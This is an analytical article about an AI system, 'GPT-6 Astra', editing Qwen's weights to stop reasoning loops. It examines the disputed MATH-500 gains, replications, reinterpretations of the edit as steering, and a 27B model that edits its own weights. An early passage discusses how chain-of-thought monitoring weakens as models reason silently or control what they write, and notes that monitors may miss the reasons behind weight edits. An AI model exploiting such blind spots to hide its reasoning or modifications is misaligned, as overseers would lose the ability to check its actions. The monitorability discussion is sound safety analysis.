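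Astra improved most on tasks that require several steps in sequence. In one, each lookup determines where to look next, as when a list gives everyone's manager and the question asks for the manager of someone's manager's manager. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached that level on four. The suite has too few long tasks to determine the horizon precisely, but a jump of this size is hard to explain by the choice of tasks.

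Judging the size of weights is probably easier to do silently than such a chain of lookups. A transformer can process hundreds of lines in parallel and compare them afterwards, because no line depends on the result of another. But to work out what a network does with a particular input, it has to go through the network's layers in order, since each needs the output of the one before.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which is a separate problem for monitoring. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures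 of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

AISI reached a similar view on 2 December from its own pre-release tests of models, which indicate that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Monitors can still review a model's actions, but this may not be enough, for example when the action is an edit to a network. In the car experiment, a monitor would have seen about 6,000 changed numbers. If Astra never wrote down the reasons for some of them, the monitor would have had to work out from the weights what those changes do.

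## What the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% measures

The 40-point rise on MATH-500 could mean that Astra's edit stopped Qwen from looping, made it more useful to people who run it with default settings, or taught it some mathematics. The answer depends heavily on the 7.9% baseline, which the MIT team measured in thinking mode, a setting that is off by default. The day after the post appeared, a reader ran the unedited model with thinking off and got about the same score as the edited model.

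### The model card's settings

The MIT tests differ from the recommendations on the model card in three ways:

| Setting | MIT tests | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | On | Off by default, with a warning about loops when it is on |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 in thinking mode, or 0.6 for coding and image tasks |
| Token limit | 32,768 | 32,768 for most queries, 81,920 for competition mathematics |

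The remaining settings match the MIT team's. The version of Qwen downloaded through Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, also has a temperature of 1 and a presence penalty of 1.5.

A lower temperature can make a loop harder to leave. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in play, and the one that continues the loop leads the other by 2 points. The chance of picking the other token is then:

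- at temperature 1.0: 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 12%
- at temperature 0.6: 1 / (1 + e^(2/0.6)) ≈ 3%

The team's choice of a 0.6 temperature may therefore have lowered the original model's score. But it probably doesn't explain most of the looping, because the card's warning about loops applies to the recommended settings too. Syed also cites work by Pipis and colleagues, who trace looping to errors in learning that a higher temperature only partly hides. The choice of 0.6 isn't unusual either, since the hosting company mittwald uses it in its example of how to run Qwen with thinking on.

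The longer token limit would help an answer that is still making progress, but not one that is repeating itself. A run in thinking mode at temperature 1.0 with 81,920 tokens would show the combined effect of the two departures.

### The original model with thinking off

On 3 November, Carlos Toledo opened issue 4 on the MIT team's log repository. Toledo had first repeated the team's test of the unedited model, which scored 7.2%, with 93.1% of answers reaching the token limit. Toledo then turned thinking off, switched to the sampling settings Qwen recommends for that mode, and kept the limit at 32,768 tokens. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model then scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how Toledo counted the answers. Toledo concluded that the unedited model with these settings scores about the same as the edited model with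 the MIT team's settings.

Of Toledo's 2,000 answers, about 1,860 ran out of tokens with the MIT settings and only 6 with Qwen's. Those 6 can't account for the range from 44.0% to 51.7%, a difference of about 154 answers. The difference probably comes from finished answers that are correct under the more lenient count but not the other, such as those with the right number in the wrong format.

Even with thinking off, the original model has no single score, partly because the result depends on the token limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score fell to 30.0%, and Toledo agreed that it "depends on the token limit as much as on the model." If Toledo counted the same way both times, about one answer in seven was correct but took more than 8,000 tokens, which is surprisingly long for a mode without a separate chain of thought. Syed got 41.0% for the same mode with a limit of no more than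 about 8,000 tokens, but used software that always picked the highest-scoring token.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) correctly points out that Toledo's 44% isn't directly comparable to the edited model's score, because the two ran under different settings. This matters for isolating the effect of the edit, but less to someone who just wants good answers from Qwen, since they can change the settings.

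### Both models in both modes

Jonathan Coletti's replication makes the comparison that Toledo's lacked, by testing the original and the edited model with thinking on and off. Novaknown reports these MATH-500 scores, in percent:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited | 50.2 | 43.6 |
| Change | +42.8 | −2.2 |

The edit greatly improves the model's score in thinking mode but slightly lowers it in the default mode, where thinking is off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is −4.3 to −0.1 points, which barely excludes zero. In the default mode, the edited model also scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval.

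Syed found a similar drop on MATH-500 with thinking off, from 41.0% to 37.2%. That is 19 problems out of 500, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the edit had no effect. But in the same mode, Syed found that the model's score rose from 55.5% to 57.3% on GSM8K and from 34.1% to 36.6% on HumanEval, a programming test. The edit probably causes a small loss on MATH-500, since two people found one independently, but the evidence for other tasks is mixed.

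A loss like this wouldn't be surprising, because the edit also interferes with ordinary reasoning. With thinking off, Qwen rarely gets stuck in loops, so the edit has little to prevent and its effects are mostly side effects.

Novaknown concludes that people who downloaded the edited model got a slightly worse one, which is true if they leave thinking off. For those willing to turn it on, the edited model's best score is 50.2%, against 45.8% for the original, a lead of 4.4 points, or about 22 problems. But this lead requires long answers, which averaged 21,966 tokens in Syed's run with the MIT settings. The lead disappears with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where Syed measured 24.0% for the edited model with thinking on, well below the original's 41.0% with thinking off.

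Under the second interpretation of the headline score, the edit doesn't make Qwen better as people normally use it. Turning thinking off raises the original model's score from 7.4% to 45.8%. This 38.4-point gain is most of the 42.8 points that the edit adds in thinking mode, and it requires changing one setting rather than 20 hours of Astra's work.

The MIT team answers this objection in the post's FAQ. According to Novaknown, the team writes that it chose "a reasonable setting where the model loops" and that turning thinking off raises the score but "does not fix the weights." This is a good defence of the experiment, because a repair has to be tested where the fault occurs, and the team ran both models under the same conditions. If the question is whether Astra can find and repair a fault in a language model, it doesn't matter that changing a setting avoids this one, and other faults may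 have no such workaround.

It is a weaker defence of the headline number. Astra's assignment was to make Qwen better at mathematics, so readers will naturally take 7.9% as a measure of what Qwen can do. Novaknown complains that the team turned on the mode Qwen's developers warn about and then measured the repair against it. This describes the settings accurately but makes an openly documented choice sound like a trick. Maier, who thought highly of the team's openness, also listed the missing comparison with other sampling settings among the experiment's limits. Printing the thinking-off score next to the other two would have prevented most of the dispute.

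### When the loops begin

The case that the edit reduces looping is much stronger. Novaknown gives the share of answers that reached the token limit after each of Astra's three runs, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share that finished:

| Version of Qwen | Answers that finished | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Edit made with 10 passes | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| Edit made with 25 passes | 13.6% | 14.1% |
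| Edit made with 50 passes | 66.9% | 48.1% |

The two weaker edits barely changed Qwen's score or how often it finished its answers. The score jumped only when Qwen finished most of its answers. In the first three rows, the score almost equals the share of finished answers, presumably because the few problems Qwen finished were easy.

The software stopped each answer from either model at 32,768 tokens, so no one could have observed a loop that began later. Some readers misunderstood how this limit relates to the loops. Goedecke wrote that Qwen got stuck "after 32k tokens", that the original model had solved every problem needing fewer tokens than that, and that the edit let it work on mathematics for longer.

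The loops begin much earlier. When Syed stopped the original model at 4,096 tokens, it had finished reasoning in only one or two of 500 answers, and doubling the limit raised the number to three. The problems don't require such long answers. With thinking off, the same model solved about two in five of them within Syed's shorter limits. Goedecke's mistake implies that the original model was good at math and failed only on very long problems, but in thinking mode it failed on nearly all problems. His broader argument, that a human researcher could have made the same repair, doesn't depend on this mistake.

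The edited model is slow to finish, too. Under the MIT settings its median answer took 23,000 tokens, and Syed calculated how it would have scored with shorter limits, counting only finished answers:

| Token limit | Edited model, thinking on |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 6.7% |
| About 16,000 | 27.5% |
| 32,768 | 52.1% |

Almost half of the final score therefore comes from answers that took more than 16,000 tokens. This makes the remaining third harder to interpret, because an answer that reaches the limit may be looping or reasoning slowly towards a result, and the MIT team's count of cut-off answers doesn't separate the two.

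### Whether the edit added mathematical skill

If Astra had taught Qwen mathematics, some improvement should appear with thinking off, where loops are rare. Neither Coletti nor Syed found any in that mode on MATH-500. Astra's failure to improve Gemma, which rarely loops, also suggests that the edit did not teach Qwen mathematics.

Cohen and Shapira (2026) had trained a network to write weight changes from a description of a task. In their view, given in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, Astra's edit stopped a loop and "didn't teach the model mathematics."

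Syed's measurements suggest that the original model could already finish its reasoning, although they concern a different edit from Astra's. Syed trained a small edit by gradient descent, which also made Qwen finish its reasoning, and then ran the original model on the resulting texts. At the point where the edited model had ended its reasoning, the original model assigned a median probability of about 88% to ending it there. The original model hardly ever reaches such a point when it generates its own text.

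Syed nevertheless considers it plausible that Astra's edit improves how Qwen reasons, while the trained edit gets it to stop once it is done. When the model with Astra's edit finishes its reasoning, it is right 76.8% of the time. When Syed combined the two edits, with the trained one at half strength, the model finished 91.8% of its answers and scored 62.2%, more than the original model has reached in any mode.

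That can be true even if the edit added no mathematical ability. Thinking mode lets a model try a second approach or catch an arithmetic slip, and Qwen's developers trained it to do so. A model that reasons at length without looping should do better than one that answers directly, so 62.2% could be closer to what thinking mode was always capable of. The answers that finish are also probably those to the easier problems, which inflates the 76.8%.

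The total scores can't show whether the edit gave Qwen new skills or repaired its access to skills it already had, because two models that each solve half of MATH-500 may solve different halves. A better test would give the original model many attempts at every problem, in both modes, and look for problems that only the edited model ever solves. A substantial number of those would suggest new skill. Until someone finds them, the existing results better support repaired access.

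### Headlines and the post's own wording

Most of the coverage reported the numbers correctly but described them misleadingly. Franzen opened by writing that the MIT team had raised Qwen's mathematics score "roughly sixfold", which is correct (48.1 / 7.9 ≈ 6.1). Three paragraphs later, Franzen explained that the improvement came primarily from correcting repetitive reasoning, and the article's table includes the share of answers that reached the token limit. But the headline was about better "math performance". Slashdot's *MIT Researchers Used GPT-6 Astra To Edit Qwen's Open Weights Directly* (2026) relayed the same report with "Boosting Math Scores" in its headline, which is more accurate because the scores did rise.

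Coverage in other languages followed the same pattern. The Chinese headline of ifanr's *GPT-6 Astra 爆改 Qwen 大脑* (2026) says Qwen's mathematics results soared, while the article's summary attributes the gain mainly to fixing repetitive reasoning, not to new knowledge. An item on a Russian Linux news site, *GPT-6 Astra значительно улучшила результаты Qwen в решении математических задач* (2026), begins with a sixfold improvement and then explains the loops. It credits the MIT researchers with discovering them, whereas the post credits Astra. Each version is partly right, because the prompt had already mentioned looping.

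Another headline Novaknown found, "6× Better at Math", went further and is wrong. A reader would expect the new Qwen to solve six times as many problems as the original, but in its default mode it solves slightly fewer.

The MIT post is more careful than these headlines. According to Novaknown, the team writes in the body that "Fixing loops, however, is not the same as making a model better at math". Novaknown objects that the opening summary leaves this out and goes straight to the scores. That isn't quite fair, because Takehi and colleagues' summary describes the reasoning loops and mentions the warning about them in Qwen's model card before giving the rise from 7.9% to 48.1%. It also specifies that the rise holds "with the same sampling settings". But it doesn't indicate that a different setting would have brought the original model to about the same score.

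The caveat reached the press fairly quickly. By 5 November, Radar Digital had put Toledo's finding directly under its headline. But the caveat had a smaller audience than the original announcement. Wang and colleagues note that one post on X by Takehi drew nearly 10 million views. In that post, as Franzen quotes it, Takehi described models "diagnosing failures and patching them directly", which fits the Qwen result better than most of the headlines did.

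## Whether the edit was a new method

Takehi and colleagues say Astra "natively" edited Qwen's weights, and use the same word for how it read the small game networks. They contrast this with Adam and Muon, the fixed formulas that turn slopes into weight changes during ordinary training. They expect models that reason about weights to replace these formulas soon. Four technical replies in November examined how Astra had made the Qwen edit. Two appeared the day after the post and argued the method was familiar. The other two, later in the month, reduced the edit to a few lines of algebra and tried to improve on it.

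### One name for two techniques

Honnibal compares the MIT post to a magic show. A magician may repeat a trick using a different method each time, so that each performance seems to rule out the audience's explanation of the previous one. Readers of the post learn first that Astra can name a game without tools, then that it can improve a real language model, and may conclude that it can do both without tools. No experiment shows this, because Astra used Python in every experiment on a real language model. The post's summary makes the mistake easy by describing what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and then introducing the Qwen edit with "Likewise".

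The distinction matters because one technique that worked in both settings would be far more remarkable than two separate ones. Honnibal argues that if Astra could write a small network from scratch and repair a large one in the same way, it would have to understand what a set of weights does as a whole. With two techniques, each result has a more ordinary explanation: Astra translated a known strategy into a small network, and it analysed a large one with code. Willison agreed that the two topics should be treated separately and pursued only the first, which he found more interesting.

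Honnibal's objection is to the presentation and does not undermine the individual results. The post does define its experiments by something they share, which is that Astra changed or interpreted weights by reasoning and was not allowed to write a training loop. But a definition based on a restriction can cover very different activities, so the novelty of each has to be judged separately. People had already been writing the weights of small networks from scratch by hand for years.

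### What a human researcher would have tried

For the Qwen edit, Goedecke answered the question by setting out how he would have tackled a looping model himself. His plan is close to what Astra did:

| Goedecke's plan | Astra's work on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Write some reasoning texts that loop and some that don't | Wrote four pairs of short texts |
| Calculate the difference between their residual streams | Subtracted the averages to get the loop direction, u |
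| Measure how much each weight contributes to the difference | Ranked the columns by how much they write along u on looping text |
| Trim the largest contributors and test the result | Tested edits of several strengths, then reversed the top 64 columns in two layers |

Goedecke compares the procedure to Heretic, a program that removes a language model's tendency to refuse requests by finding the direction associated with refusal and taking it out of the weights. He concludes that a competent human researcher "could have and would have done" exactly what Astra did.

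He wrote the plan after reading the post, so hindsight may have influenced it. ThinkEdit, an earlier paper that Syed cites, is better evidence because it had already repaired a fault in a model's reasoning by editing the weights along one direction. The fault was reasoning that was too short, the opposite of Qwen's problem. ThinkEdit found a direction for reasoning length and edited the output matrices of about 4% of the model's attention heads. The edit covered 0.2% of the model's weights, more than ten times the share that Astra changed.

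Astra's edit does differ from the usual recipe in the last row of the table. The usual recipe trims a column, reducing what it writes along u no further than zero, as in Astra's trial with α = 1. Much of the gain came from going further and reversing what the columns write along u. Maier complains that the MIT team never compared Astra's edit with a standard removal of the direction. The α = 1 trial comes close to that comparison, but it covered only two layers. A standard removal usually covers many more and might have scored higher.

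Goedecke compares the edit to a language model writing machine code, the raw instructions that a processor runs. Models can do this, but the sensible way to make a program is still to write source code and compile it.

### The search as a linear program

Barry, who published his analysis on 9 November, was more interested in the hours that Astra spent choosing columns and strengths. His starting point is that Astra's formula changes each column by some multiple of u. One number per column is therefore enough to describe the edit:

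vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is column j of the output matrix, and vⱼ is zero for every column that Astra left alone. Placing the changes to all 3,584 columns side by side gives the change to the whole matrix:

ΔW = u vᵀ

With a again standing for the MLP's intermediate values, the edit adds this to the residual stream at each token:

ΔW × a = (v·a)u

The dot product v·a is a single number, so for any v the edit can only move the stream along u, and v determines how far it moves at each token. Astra set v by choosing which columns to edit and how large to make α, although it tried only a few of the possibilities.

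Barry realised that it is possible to state what a good v should do and have a computer calculate it. He collected tokens from Qwen's own answers, some from deep inside loops and some from well before a loop began. He then set two requirements:

- at every looping token, v·a ≤ −δ, so the edit pushes the stream away from u by at least δ
- at every productive token, −ε ≤ v·a ≤ ε, so the edit pushes by at most a small amount ε in either direction

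He wanted the v that meets these requirements and whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Each requirement is a linear inequality, and the sum can also be put in linear form, so this is a linear program. Planners use linear programs to schedule factories and deliveries, and standard software can solve them without trial and error.

A small invented example shows what the solver does. Suppose an MLP has only three intermediate values. They are (2, 1, 3) at a looping token and (0, 0, 3) at a productive one. The edit must push the looping token by −6 and leave the productive token completely alone. Here are four candidates:

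| v | Push at the looping token | Push at the productive token | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −2) | −6 | −6 | 2 |
| (0, −6, 0) | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| (−2, −2, 0) | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | −6 | 0 | 3 |

The first candidate has the smallest sum but fails the second requirement, because the third value is just as large in ordinary reasoning as in a loop. Among the other candidates, the best uses only the first value, which is twice as large as the second at the looping token, so the same change gives twice the push. Minimising the sum therefore tends to concentrate the edit on a few columns and leave the rest at zero. The solver chooses the columns and the strengths together, whereas Astra had handled them separately.

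No v meets every requirement on Qwen's real activations, so Barry let the solver break some of them at a penalty. He kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved the program again with the others fixed at zero. A standard solver took more than 20 minutes each time, so he wrote one for graphics processors that gets within 0.2% of the best solution in about a minute. Astra's search for v had taken about 8 hours.

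He tested two versions. One used Astra's u. For the other, he found a direction without any language model to write the texts: a simple repetition detector labelled the tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and he subtracted the average of one group from that of the other. The scores are percentages, and the unedited model scored 7.0% on MATH-500 in the same tests:

| Edit | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
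|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction found without a language model | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

With Astra's direction, the linear program does about as well as Astra's edit, with small differences in both directions, and changes one eighth as many weights. The version without Astra's direction is stronger evidence against the claim that Astra surpasses conventional algorithms. It uses a repetition detector, some averages and a solver, and it adds 40.8 points on MATH-500, 93% of the 43.9 that Astra's edit adds.

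But both of Barry's versions edit layers 15 and 19, which Astra had chosen, and he tuned the program's settings on 128 separate problems. He also knew from the logs that moving the stream along a single direction would be enough. His result shows that a conventional algorithm can replace most of Astra's search once someone has worked out what to search for.

The choice of layers could probably be automated too. Qwen has 24 layers, so a script could test each one alone in 24 tests, or every pair in 276. If a script that wasn't given Astra's choice of layers reached a similar score, Astra's only remaining contribution would be the idea of the repair.

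### Steering with a variable strength

On 17 November, Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu, Tianhao Wang and Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, gave the most direct response to the use of the word "natively", arguing that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering.

Ordinary steering adds c × u to the residual stream at every token, where c is a number that the researcher picks in advance. Astra's edit adds (v·a)u, which is the same thing except that c now depends on the intermediate values. Putting in Astra's v gives:

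c = −α × (what the edited columns originally wrote along u)

Take a single column with a component of 0.5 along u, and let α be 6. The intermediate values in this example are invented:

| Token | Intermediate value | Original column writes | Edit adds | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 2 | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Productive | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1 |

The edit pushes five times as hard at the looping token as at the productive one, whereas a fixed c would push equally hard at both.

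This kind of steering also existed before Astra. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* had shown on a toy task that a fixed vector can be insufficient, and proposed adding a vector that depends linearly on the current activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe every neuron in an MLP as a "context-gated steering vector", because it adds its own fixed column to the stream in an amount that depends on the context. In this view, an MLP is always steering the model, and Astra changed the directions in which 128 of its neurons steer.

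Any change to an output matrix adds ΔW × a to the stream, a vector that depends on the activations. This is also true of ordinary training of the same matrix, so the algebra alone doesn't settle whether Astra's edit was steering. The stronger reason to call it steering is that all the changes in a layer lie along one direction, which Astra had calculated from contrasting texts, as steering researchers do.

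Barry reports that a steering vector does the same job as the edit, which suggests that the edit's variable strength helps little. Syed's measurements may explain why. The amount that the 64 edited neurons write along u varies a lot from token to token, with a standard deviation larger than its average in both layers. But little of this variation separates loops from ordinary reasoning, so Astra's edit pushes against both, much like a fixed vector that pushes equally hard against everything.

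Syed similarly found that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model had about the same effect as one of the small edits he trained by gradient descent. On the first 96 problems of MATH-500, with short answers, the original model scored 11.5%, the model with the trained edit 42.7%, and the model with the three vectors 45.8%.

Even if a fixed vector is enough, there is a practical reason to change the weights. Steering needs software that adds the vector every time the model runs, while an edited model works anywhere the original does. The obvious place to store a fixed vector would be a layer's biases, but Qwen's linear layers have none. Changing the columns of an output matrix avoids the need for them. The edit is therefore a convenient way to package steering, but well short of a new way to optimise networks.

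Wang and colleagues also used their analysis to improve the edit. Each entry of Astra's v is −α times something already in the weights, so Astra could strengthen, weaken or reverse signals that the MLP was already writing along u, but it couldn't make the push depend on other signs of a loop. The San Diego team kept Astra's direction and trained a "sensing vector" to determine how strongly to push at each token, which made the edit more effective. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the MIT team had forbidden Astra to train anything. Still, the linear program and the sensing vector both suggest that ordinary optimisation does at least as well as Astra on the part of the job that took Astra longest.

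### Why eight short texts worked so well

The part that took Astra 15 minutes has held up better. Wang and colleagues found that the direction derived from Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than one derived from Qwen's real outputs. They consider the invented texts the clever part of the edit, and their post's subtitle credits Astra with "clever use of synthetic data".

Barry's table gives a rough idea of the size of the advantage. With the same layers and the same type of linear program, Astra's direction scored 3.9 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.2 points higher on GSM8K than the direction from Qwen's own answers, but 0.7 points lower on IFEval. The advantage could be larger without the linear program, which can partly make up for a poor direction by choosing columns that are quiet during productive reasoning.

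There are thousands of real outputs, and they contain the loops that the edit has to stop, but their looping and productive passages differ in other ways too. Loops come late in an answer, after Qwen has written thousands of tokens, while productive passages come early. The two kinds of passage may also come from different problems. Subtracting one average from the other preserves all these differences.

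In a simplified residual stream with two numbers, the first might rise with repetition and the second with position in the text. Real answers might average (4, 3) in loops and (0, 0) before them. This gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), so an edit along it would also disturb how the model tracks position. Short texts of similar length about the same problem might average (4, 0) with repetition and (0, 0) without it, which gives (1, 0), a direction that reflects only repetition. This is probably why eight well-matched texts could do better than a large collection of real ones, but confirming it would require a test with real passages matched for length and topic.

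Astra took similar care in a different experiment. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), it worked on a robot's control network that did worse when the written instruction contained an extra tag. The robot succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts with the tag and 20 of 24 without it. Astra again collected matched pairs and averaged the differences to get a vector d. It then removed everything in d that could come from ordinary variation:

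u = (d − QQᵀd) / |d − QQᵀd|

The columns of Q are directions that the network uses for normal instructions, for paraphrases of them, and for the robot's position. QQᵀd is the part of d that lies along those directions. In the toy example, if the difference d is (4, 3) and Q contains only the position direction (0, 1), then QQᵀd is (0, 3), and subtracting it from d leaves (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this gives Astra the direction (1, 0), which has no position component.

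In the robot experiment, Astra also had to improvise a nonstandard way to get the data for a standard method, subtracting averages. The tools it had been given displayed attention patterns but not the vectors it wanted to average, so it temporarily rewrote some of the network's weights to make the vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, come out through the tool it used to run the network. It undid these changes before testing the repair.

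### What took skill

Most of the individual steps in the Qwen edit were routine, and the formula for the columns was a stronger version of one that researchers already used. By 19 November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had given the model they studied in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* a built-in function for it, which calculates W − αuuᵀW. Choosing v was an optimisation problem, which Astra solved slowly.

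The skill was in combining the steps. Without human guidance, Astra had to turn the prompt's hint about looping into a diagnosis, think of using matched texts, decide where in the network to intervene, include a random direction as a check, and keep increasing the strength past the point of complete removal. Interpretability researchers make such decisions routinely, but making them well over many hours is harder than carrying out any one of them.

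How much Astra understood about Qwen is less clear. Ahmed warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score "may have been found by search rather than by understanding". In the Qwen run, Astra chose the direction based on an idea about what was wrong, but it found the columns and strength mostly by trial and error.

Syed's trained edit also raises doubts about what u represents. It writes almost at right angles to u, in layers 0 to 2, and leaves the amount of u in the stream during loops nearly unchanged. Yet the edited model finished about two thirds of its answers within 4,096 tokens, where the original finished almost none, so Qwen can stop looping without much change in u. Astra had found one direction that can be used to reduce looping, and there are evidently others. The MIT summary's statement that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights" makes the fault sound more specific than it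 is.

If the whole edit were routine, other capable models should be able to do it too. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several on 42 tasks, using networks ranging from controllers with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. It found that frontier agents could read small networks and write working controllers but "cannot yet patch language models". The agents also couldn't tell an impossible edit from a hard one. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.546.

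These failures could mean that Astra is unusually skilled, that Qwen's loops were unusually easy to repair, or both. The second explanation is plausible because more than nine in ten of Qwen's answers failed in the same way, and a push along one direction stopped most of those failures. Giving Astra a language model whose mistakes have several unrelated causes would help separate the two explanations, because a push along one direction would not be enough to repair it.

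The MIT researchers don't appear to have replied publicly to Barry or the San Diego team. They could accept nearly all of the technical analysis and still keep their term, because their definition requires only that a language model changes the weights by reasoning and without a training loop. An edit that meets this definition can also be activation steering. The comparison with conventional algorithms is harder to defend for this experiment, now that a repetition detector and a linear program have come within about three points of Astra's MATH-500 score.

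## A 27B model that edits its own weights

In the MIT experiments, Astra was far more capable than the language models it edited. Takehi and colleagues left it to future work to see whether a model could edit its own weights. On 18 November, Fan and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had done so. The edit from its best session raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In a separate test, the model found a damaged matrix in a copy of itself and partly repaired it.

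They use "self-rewriting" to mean that a model changes its own weights by its own reasoning, without gradients or training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had earlier had a model write "self-edits" in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), but these were training data and settings, which ordinary fine-tuning then used to change the weights.

### Tools and limits

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded answers. It can then run Python code up to 200 times to inspect its weights and write new ones. It also has 20 batched forward passes, each of which can produce up to 512 answers or record the residual stream on up to 256 texts. The software blocks any code that uses gradients or optimisers.

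The model reasons with its original weights throughout the session. Its edits go into a separate set of weights, which the software loads only for tests, so a bad edit can't impair the reasoning needed to undo it. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the editor as a frozen copy of the model.

The tools included ready-made helpers for finding the direction between two groups of vectors and for weakening a direction in a matrix, two of the main steps in Astra's edit of the smaller Qwen.

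The instructions also required the model to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, and to test every edit against the original weights. The opening summary gave the share of answers that had run out of tokens and the share of finished answers that were correct. In one session these were 80.5% and 96%, so the model could see with little investigation that its answers were too long. It still had to decide which layers to change, how, and by how much.

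### The paired test

To find out whether an edit helps, the model can have the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose it does this with 100 problems and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Problems | Edited minus original |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Only the edited model right | 12 | +1 |
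| Only the original right | 3 | −1 |

The edited model scores 72% and the original 63%, a difference of 9 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is the standard deviation of the last column divided by the square root of the number of problems:

0.38 / √100 = 0.038, or 3.8 points

Both models answered the same 100 problems, so the difference in their scores can't come from one model getting an easier set. If they had answered different sets, the standard error would have been about 6.6 points.

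The models agree on 85 problems, so only the other 15 can help show which model is better. The edited model won 12 of those. If the edit had no effect, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of the edited model winning at least 12 would be less than 2%.

### An edit withdrawn and an edit kept

The 27B model's first session had a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. One of its practice answers reached the result, 6, then repeated the same four sentences until it hit the limit. The model compared the residual stream at different points in this answer and found that the stream returned to almost the same state every 32 tokens. It then used the difference between this answer and a finished one as its direction, and removed half of that direction from ten matrices.

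The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked, but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it. A single pair of answers was a poor basis for a direction. The long answers also slowed every test, so the model used only 7 of its 20 passes before its three and a half hours ran out.

For the second session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, and the model used all 20 passes. It began with layers 56 and 48, near the end of its 64 layers, because finished and unfinished answers differed most there. These edits did harm in its tests. It then moved to layer 8, calculated a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from two output matrices. The edit came out ahead in all three of its tests, so the model submitted it.

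On the 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem and the token limit back at 16,384, this edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. The edited model got 289 answers right where the original was wrong, and the reverse happened 247 times. An edit with no effect would do at least this well about 4% of the time. The gain is small and could still be luck, particularly since Fan and colleagues also tested three later edits.

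### Eight more sessions

Those three edits came from a second set of sessions with stricter rules. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model had never been able to see. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions in full:

| Session | Edit | Change in the final check | Decision | Accuracy on unseen problems |
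|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Log decay rate +0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

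The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. The gain from session 1 is indistinguishable from zero.

Two sessions under an earlier version of these rules had produced no edit. Including those and the first two sessions, the 27B model completed 12 attempts to improve itself, and three led to a significantly better model.

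The session 2 edit resembles Astra's. The model measured the direction in which its finished and unfinished answers differed and reversed that direction in the last layer's output matrices, at strength α = 5.

Session 8 did something simpler. It changed the 48 of the model's 64 layers that use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a summary of the text so far. The summary fades a little with every token. The share that survives one token is:

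k = e^(−A × ln(1 + e^(x + b)))

A is a stored decay rate, x depends on the current token, and b is the time-step bias. If A is 0.1 and x + b is −2, k is about 0.987, and 28% of the summary remains after 100 tokens. Adding 0.5 to b lowers k to about 0.980, and 13% remains. According to the model's explanation, faster forgetting helps keep its long reasoning from getting stuck.

This edit adds 0.5 to the same kind of weight throughout the network. A script that tried a handful of values could have found it without reading the residual stream. Four of the five edits that reached the final check adjusted how fast these layers forget, and only session 2's used a measured direction. The best result is good evidence that the model can run useful experiments on itself, but weaker evidence that it "diagnoses its own failure", as the abstract puts it. A comparison with random edits under the same budget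 would help distinguish these abilities, but the paper doesn't include one for the 27B model.

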